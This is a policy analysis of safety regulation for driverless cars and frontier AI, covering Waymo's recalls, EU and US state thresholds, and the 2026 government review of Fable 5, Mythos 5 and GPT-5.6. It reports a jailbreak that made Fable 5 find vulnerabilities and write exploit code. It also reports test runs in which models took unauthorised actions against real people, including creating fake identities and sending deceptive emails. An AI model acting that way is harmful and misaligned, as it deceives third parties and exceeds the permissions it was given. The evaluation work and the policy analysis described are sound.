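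Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. Di Lillo and colleagues partly answered this with a second benchmark limited to newer vehicles, and Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Nobody has made an equally good comparison with sober, experienced professional drivers, who would be the fairest standard for a taxi company.

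Driverless cars haven't yet driven far enough for deaths to show much about their safety. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have two or three in 200 million. A company no safer than average would have about a 30% chance of recording one or none over that distance. Counting deaths also raises the question of fault. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor crashes happen much more often, so researchers can draw conclusions about them from far fewer miles. Fewer minor crashes probably mean fewer deaths, but the ratio of deaths to minor crashes may differ between software and people, whose fatal crashes often involve speed or alcohol.

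The published results also don't cover everything Waymo does now. Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in late 2025, after the period covered by the 56.7 million-mile study, and its freeway driving led to problems for the company in 2026.

### Recalls and a freeway ban

Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. The agency is checking whether the fix worked, since most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo had reported no collisions in these incidents.

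On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Similar incursions had occurred on 18 May (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard". It had decided earlier corrective measures were not enough (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

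The ban will last until Waymo proves that it has fixed the problem, but the company can still use ordinary streets. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other cities, though California's order did not apply there. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter), this was the second time in 2026 that the company had halted freeway rides in California. Later in November, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because of problems with closed freeway lanes and failures to obey police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

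This is consistent with the crash studies. A fleet can have far fewer collisions than human drivers and still handle one unusual situation badly every time, because its cars run much the same software. The school bus violations would barely change Waymo's crash rate unless a car hit a child. Regulators learned of the danger because they counted violations as well as crashes.

The freeway ban also shows how a condition can fit the problem. A categorical rule would probably have kept driverless cars off freeways from the start or let them stay after the incursions. The DMV could allow them, see what went wrong and close freeways to one company. But Waymo's cars had been entering work zones since at least May, and road crews bore that risk while the DMV waited for evidence.

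### Why this is harder for general-purpose AI

Monitoring works for driverless cars partly because minor crashes are common enough for regulators to compare companies, as they could with Cruise and Waymo, before many people die. The worst dangers of general-purpose AI may not come with as many small accidents to learn from. A regulator can learn something about fraud from a model that helps thousands of people write bad phishing emails, but very little about whether that model would help somebody make a biological weapon.

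Mileage is just as important. FMCSA never knew how far its exempt truck drivers drove, which weakened every comparison it made, whereas each driverless car logs its own distance. An AI developer can count conversations, but miles on similar streets are roughly equal in risk and conversations are not. A model's answers to a billion recipe requests don't show how it would respond to a competent attacker. Driverless cars can also be compared with human drivers, a benchmark people already accept, but there is no agreed human rate of, say, helping criminals break into computers against which to judge a model.

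Evidence of an AI incident is also easier to hide. A car crash happens in public and often injures somebody who can complain, but when a criminal misuses a model, the only record may be in the developer's logs. An AI company in Cruise's position could leave the worst part of an incident out of its report with much less risk that another agency had the full story.

Developers can stop a hosted model (one that runs on the company's own computers) about as fast as Waymo can stop its fleet. They can also restrict it to certain customers or turn off a dangerous function, much as the DMV closed the freeways. They can do none of this with a model whose weights are openly released. Even a hosted model is harder to confine than a car, which has a map of where it may drive, because on the day a general-purpose model is released, a customer can use it for something its developer never tested.

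Regulators could narrow some of these gaps by collecting data from developers of hosted models on how often people try to get dangerous help and how often the safeguards fail, even if no harm follows. These incidents would be the AI equivalent of school bus violations. Without random checks of the logs, though, regulators would have to trust developers to report them accurately.

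## Compute and revenue thresholds in AI law

California allows a driverless taxi onto public roads only after officials have accepted the company's evidence. For general-purpose AI models, the EU's AI Act and the state laws of California, New York and Illinois instead set thresholds that determine which developers have extra duties. A developer that carries out those duties can release a model without anyone's approval.

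### The EU threshold and its exceptions

The AI Act puts general-purpose models in two tiers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the lower tier generally starts at 10²³ FLOP of training compute and covers models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers must document these models, tell the businesses that build on them what the models can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The upper tier, for models with "systemic risk", covers those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

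In the upper tier, developers must also test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and reduce any large-scale risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from theft and tampering. Developers of free open-source models can skip some of the lower tier's paperwork, but they lose that exemption once a model reaches the upper tier.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers usually know early because, according to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*), training takes considerable planning and companies allocate the computing power in advance.

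The threshold is a rebuttable presumption, like British Columbia's 120-degree vision standard after the Grismer case. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a developer argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer has to prove this, and the Commission must reject arguments without enough evidence. The duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold and continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end only when it notifies the developer. A rebuttal is therefore of little use to a company that expects to replace the model within months.

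Rebuttals should become easier to win. The legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones, which keep improving, while the 10²⁵ threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, was roughly at that threshold, so a developer that only just crosses it today can fairly say that its model is far behind the leaders. Yet a model years behind the leaders can still help a criminal. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on how to define frontier AI, distinguished two meanings of the term early in the debate: the most advanced models at any given time, and all models above some level of risk. The EU's test uses the first meaning, although the second is closer to what worries people.

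The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation or successful rebuttal. The law requires it to publish a list of the models in the upper tier, which should eventually show how it designates models and rules on rebuttals.

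The Act also addresses Carpenter and Ezell's concern about how much a model must change before it counts as a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This can produce odd results. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, another company could use almost 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it without taking on those duties, though a new model trained with that much compute would belong in the upper tier. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says it will still look at individual cases.

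The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Three weeks later, its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October, the rules faced their first enforcement test, over incidents at AI labs (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

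### High-risk uses and how to leave the list

The AI Act regulates uses separately from models. It lists sensitive ones, such as hiring and policing, and treats any AI system built for them as high-risk, however little computing went into it. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system on the list can still escape the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights and does one of the following:

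- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement
- does preparatory work for an assessment

Software that puts job applicants' CVs into a standard format would probably not be classed as high-risk. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and this includes software that predicts from personal data which applicants will perform well.

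The Commission decides whether a model escapes the compute presumption, but here the company decides for itself. It must write down its reasons before it sells the system, show them to national authorities on request, and enter the system in an EU database. Self-assessment is practical because there are far more hiring tools than giant models, but it risks the problem Bommasani and colleagues described, in which most companies conclude that a rule does not cover them. The database at least gives officials a list of systems to check, which trucking regulators did not have for the safe drivers who never applied for an exemption.

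The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended these rules in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that already have their own safety laws. The technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. The European Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline to give companies guidelines on the high-risk category. In May it published a draft for comment, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

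The Omnibus kept the registration duty for systems that leave the high-risk class but shortened the form. It also clarified an exemption for older systems. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that design without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. The deadline therefore acts as another threshold, giving companies a good reason to release systems in November 2027 instead of January 2028. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

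None of this changed the 10²⁵ threshold or the procedures for rebuttal and designation. The Omnibus did add a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer breaks the ban by selling a system that is intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Under this ban, unlike under a compute threshold, two companies could sell equally capable image generators and only the one with poor filters would be breaking the law.

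### The three state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 came first and inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement these laws. The New York details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit rule comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

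| Law | Who has duties | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP or designated by the Commission | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, prevent theft |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
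| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

A safety framework is a company's own account of how it will find and manage severe risks. The states let developers decide most of what goes into their frameworks, then hold them to what they have written. The American Enterprise Institute considers this the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and giving officials the means to check them. Illinois has gone furthest on checking, since an outside auditor will examine each large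 developer every year.

The state penalties are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, or 3%. Cruise's experience in California suggests that losing permission to operate matters more to a company than even large fines. Of these authorities, the European Commission has the clearest power to restrict a model.

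The revenue threshold exempts small companies and university laboratories from the duties reserved for large developers, but revenue is a poor proxy for danger. A new company can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very large model before it has sold anything, and it would still be exempt. A company with a harmless model and a big advertising business could far exceed the threshold.

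### How compute misjudges danger

Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying a model's parameters (its weights) by the number of tokens (pieces of words) it learns from, then by six, roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. A few weeks later DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best public model at mathematics and coding. The Commission could have designated R1, but the compute presumption would not have covered it.

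A fixed compute threshold covers fewer dangerous models over time, partly because training needs less compute than it used to and partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model gains much of the stronger model's skill with a fraction of the compute. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by R1, and one of the resulting models, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests.

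Computation after training also affects what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons at length before answering and does better on many tasks when given longer to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this undermines the main assumption behind compute thresholds, because the same model can be more or less capable depending on how much its user spends on computation. They also ask whether a hundred small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

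How to count training compute is also disputed. Training runs often crash and restart from a saved copy, and it is unclear whether the repeated work counts. It is also unclear whether to include the compute a company uses when one model writes training material for the next or finds a more efficient design for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states could answer such questions differently, so that a law would cover a model in one state but not in another. The wording of existing laws already differs. The AI Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, whereas SB 53 mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data.

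Vague counting rules also help companies that want to stay under a threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to American banking, where institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and some customers split up large payments to avoid the report. Developers would have much more reason to do something similar if crossing the threshold meant a ban rather than just paperwork. The figures would then be less reliable, even though more would depend on them.

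A fixed compute threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the lower threshold by June 2025, and companies had announced about two a month during 2024. At that pace there would be about 115 by the end of 2028, near the bottom of the forecast range, but the pace has probably risen since. Epoch estimated the compute for many of these models and could count only those that companies had announced.

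Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. It would apply to a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Regulators could keep up with that number, but older models would stop being covered because others had become bigger, whether or not the older ones were safe.

Lawmakers have tried to improve compute thresholds by adding a second criterion, and the effect depends on whether a model must meet both criteria or only one. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The first covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and also any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. It guarded against missing dangerous models, since it would have covered new models that reached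 that performance with less compute. The final version covered only models that were above 10²⁶ FLOP and had also cost more than $100 million to train. It guarded against burdening harmless models, but as prices fell, it would have exempted large models that cost less than that to train.

A regulator can also set different thresholds for different dangers. President Biden's executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP for general models but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a much smaller specialised model might help somebody design a pathogen.

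### Why lawmakers still use compute

Transformer's late 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends using compute to choose which models to test. Under its proposal, developers would test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous abilities, and regulators would restrict only the models found to have them. Thousands of small models would need no testing. Testing every new model instead would be ruinous for small companies.

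Compute is also known before a model is released, whereas the number of users or the harm done becomes known only afterward. A secret training run would be hard because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, lie to the government about it, and rely on every employee and supplier to keep quiet.

These arguments hold for the largest models, but they don't address capable models below the threshold. Transformer based its case on the observation that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. It acknowledged that o1 might weaken this pattern, and suggested counting other kinds of compute or adding a capability test. However, the compute used to answer questions is much harder to count in advance because it depends on what customers do, so a threshold that included it would lose some of the advantages of using compute.

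The Commission can extend the rules to a dangerous model below the EU threshold, but only if somebody notices it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers plan from the start both to update the number and to replace the measure itself if it stops working.

### Covering the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into advanced general-purpose AI. Officials could easily identify such companies, and the list would change much more slowly than the list of leading models. American regulators supervise banks and insurers similarly, because those companies keep changing their products and one bad decision can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast this with medicines, which rarely change after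 they go on sale.

Their proposal avoids having to define a new model. A law based on models must specify which updates require a fresh safety report, and a poor definition will either miss important changes or create too much paperwork for everyone. Under their proposal, a covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems, and also before any major decision likely to increase risk. These requirements would apply whether or not the company called the result a new model.

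A law that regulates the company also covers dangers that have little to do with any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety checks. It might also use a powerful model internally without ever releasing it. A law that applied only to the release of large models would cover none of these.

A company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, because banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and there are so few leading developers that the split would be obvious. They acknowledge a harder problem, that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the leaders, but have no good answer to it. They suggest strengthening society's defences, and note that strict controls on who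 may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

Existing laws have moved partway towards their proposal. California enacted SB 53 less than three months after their paper appeared, and it combines a compute threshold for models with a revenue threshold for companies. Many of its requirements, such as the safety framework and whistleblower protections, apply to the company as a whole. But it measures a company's size by revenue, whereas a spending threshold would also cover a well-funded developer that has nothing to sell yet.

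Lawmakers could instead define covered models by their capabilities, as the US government has done with its classified cyber threshold and as companies do in their safety policies. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward developers for not testing their models, because they would not have to report dangerous abilities they hadn't found. That objection is weaker if the government runs the tests itself.

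## The US government's review of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. Before the 60 days were up, the government had forced one company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline and held back another company's launch of GPT-5.6.

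### A classified threshold and a voluntary review

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, decides how capable a model must be at cyber tasks to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests and the threshold are classified. A developer can ask officials whether a model it is building would count, work with them to choose "trusted partners" who will get a covered model early, and let officials examine that model for up to 30 days before the partners receive it. The order doesn't limit how long the public must wait after that.

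The order therefore selects models for individual review using a categorical threshold based on capability instead of training compute. Officials run the tests themselves, which largely answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to such thresholds, at least for developers that take part.

Officials have some good reasons to keep the tests secret. A published test would show foreign hackers which skills the NSA considers dangerous, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. But a company can't plan around a threshold it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it evenly.

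The order also states that its review section does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This means only that the order creates no such power. Agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws, as a later clause states. Another clause states that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, notes that a voluntary scheme will miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new funding. The government's computers become more attractive to hackers as it collects more details of unreleased models.

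### How Anthropic's models went offline

The AI developer Anthropic had alarmed officials in April by announcing Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from general release. On 9 June, a week after the executive order, Anthropic released two products built on one new model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme.

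Relations between Anthropic and the White House were already tense. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company had access to Mythos. The White House said the company had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic withdrew the company's access, and a source close to Anthropic said no threat had been needed.

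On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both products down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat.

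In the formal letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either product, whether that person lived abroad, lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

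Nationality was a poor proxy for the danger, because an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The letter's terms didn't cover American users, and it worked as a ban on everyone only because Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. Lutnick used nationality because the authority available to him was export law, which is about foreigners.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and left the ban on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he withdrew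 the controls on both products, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The government knew exactly who would be using Mythos 5, whereas the safety of Fable 5 depended on filters that had to work for anyone in the world.

### What the jailbreak showed

The government and Anthropic still disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Both accept that it made Fable 5 identify some software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

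Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work, which its filters block to leave a wide safety margin. If so, the jailbreak's marginal risk was close to zero.

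The company had a stake in this result, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask. Two days after the shutdown, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

Officials have given several reasons for acting. Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report carried by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials also feared China would copy the model by distillation.

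Other explanations concern Anthropic's behaviour. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Officials told Politico that they had begged the company for hours and imposed the controls as a last resort. According to the summary of Politico's report in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the officials considered Amazon's findings "proof" of a national security concern.

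Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him, he said such assessments were the job of another Commerce body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026).

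Anthropic and the government may have been arguing about different things. Anthropic tested what the jailbreak had produced so far. A cautious official might care more about what else it could produce, because a jailbreak of Fable 5 gives access to a much more capable model than a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 does. An administration official made roughly this argument to Axios, saying that other models were no threat because they fell short of the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic replies that the jailbreak was narrow and never reached Fable 5's stronger abilities. The government could settle the matter by publishing evidence that it did. Without that evidence, it seems more likely that the shutdown blocked a safe deployment than that it prevented serious harm.

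The complaint about Anthropic's attitude is weaker. An official said that the company had failed to "honor" the executive order, but the framework that the order called for wasn't due until 1 August. Anthropic also says that the government helped test Fable 5's safeguards and explicitly approved its release. A source close to the company said only that Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and that they had not objected. A formal procedure would have left a record of whether officials approved the release or just didn't object.

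### What Anthropic changed

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, it is unclear why they were grounds for a shutdown.

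Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. Unless Opus 4.8 has safeguards that refuse such requests, the change improved safety very little while inconveniencing programmers. An approval regime can easily produce this kind of fix, because a company that wants its product back on the market will agree to a precaution whether or not it thinks it is useful.

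Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own staff helping to test them
- to report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and share the new safeguards it builds in response
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- to help write a voluntary standard for all leading developers

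These promises resemble monitoring conditions, and Lutnick's letter of 30 June reportedly linked the end of the controls to such promises. According to DW, they include a duty to detect and address security risks proactively. But the versions Anthropic published set no deadlines and state no penalty. Nobody outside the government knows what Anthropic would have to do to lose its permission, while truck drivers knew which lapses would end their exemptions.

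Later tests showed why monitoring is worth having. In July the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 and OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet and turned off key cyber safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. These included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours. Ordinary customers would have had the safeguards switched on. The June dispute, however, had been about people misusing a model rather than a model misbehaving by itself.

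### GPT-5.6 and the limited preview

Fable 5 was still offline when two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer".

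OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 with about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected in its announcement, saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*).

The preview covered all three sizes of GPT-5.6. OpenAI described the middle one, Terra, as about as good as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. If Terra was also about as good at hacking, holding it back added little or no protection. A threshold applied to each model separately would probably have stopped only Sol, the most powerful, and allowed the release of Terra and the smaller Luna.

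Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports, citing a source familiar with the situation, that the administration cleared all three for general release on 7 July. They went on sale two days later. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that the company changed the models during the talks. The delay was worthwhile if those changes fixed real weaknesses.

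### The framework nobody can read

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline but would not publish it. The executive order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework. An official told Axios that the government had no duty to "broadcast" things merely because they were unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with representatives of more than ten companies.

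The public knows about the framework through people who were briefed on it. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, and that a source familiar with the briefing said neither term had a clear definition. Developers may hand over a model for up to 30 days, in a form as close as possible to the one they will release. During that time the model stays in a high-security environment that logs every use, and even the developer's employees have limited access to it. Limiting employees' access is unusual and may be valuable, because the state laws on AI do not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally while others examine it.

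The framework reportedly leaves out models with open weights. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that two people at the August meeting said officials had told companies this directly. The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds, since nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released. A voluntary American scheme could have covered American open models, though it could not have done much about Chinese ones.

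Developers of open models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid a delay that their larger competitors face. But some worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and they don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework's text. The large companies had seen the rules, but most open-source developers had not.

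The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to Conner. Conner also said it was unclear whether participating companies may still share their models with foreign governments. If they may not, the UK's institute could lose the early access it uses to test American models.

The administration's next public step was another set of promises, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 30 September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and stronger internal controls, and says that the US is staying with self-regulation. A developer that has released a model since August may have gone through the 30-day review, and may say so. But without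 the framework's text, outsiders can't tell what the review required or whether officials treated that model like the others.

### How the process compares with an ordinary licence

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after public release | Three days after release to vetted partners | Before release |
| What they used | Export-control letter | Export-control letter | A request |
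| Limited access | None | From 26 June, more than 100 US institutions | From 26 June, about 20 companies |
| End of the restriction | 30 June | 30 June | 7 July, reportedly |
| Total delay | 19 days offline | 14 days offline for approved institutions | 13 days between preview and public launch |

**Legal basis.** The Commerce Department sends companies private "is-informed" letters telling them they need a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic was broader, covering every foreigner in the world.

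*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, examines the letter's two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that requires a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in listed countries. The firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual support, but it found no precedent for applying that regulation to people from every country.

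The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had taken the opposite position on cloud software in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. A court might still have sided with the department, since judges often defer to the government on national security, but the legal argument was weak for an order with such large effects.

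GPT-5.6 needed no legal basis, because OpenAI agreed to a request. It did so two weeks after watching what happened to Anthropic.

**Published criteria.** The review had no published criteria. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). It asked a dozen questions, including what standard the department had applied, whether it had held other models to the same standard, what evidence it had, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. An applicant for a truck driver's exemption could look up the answers to all of these questions about their own case. When the controls ended, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

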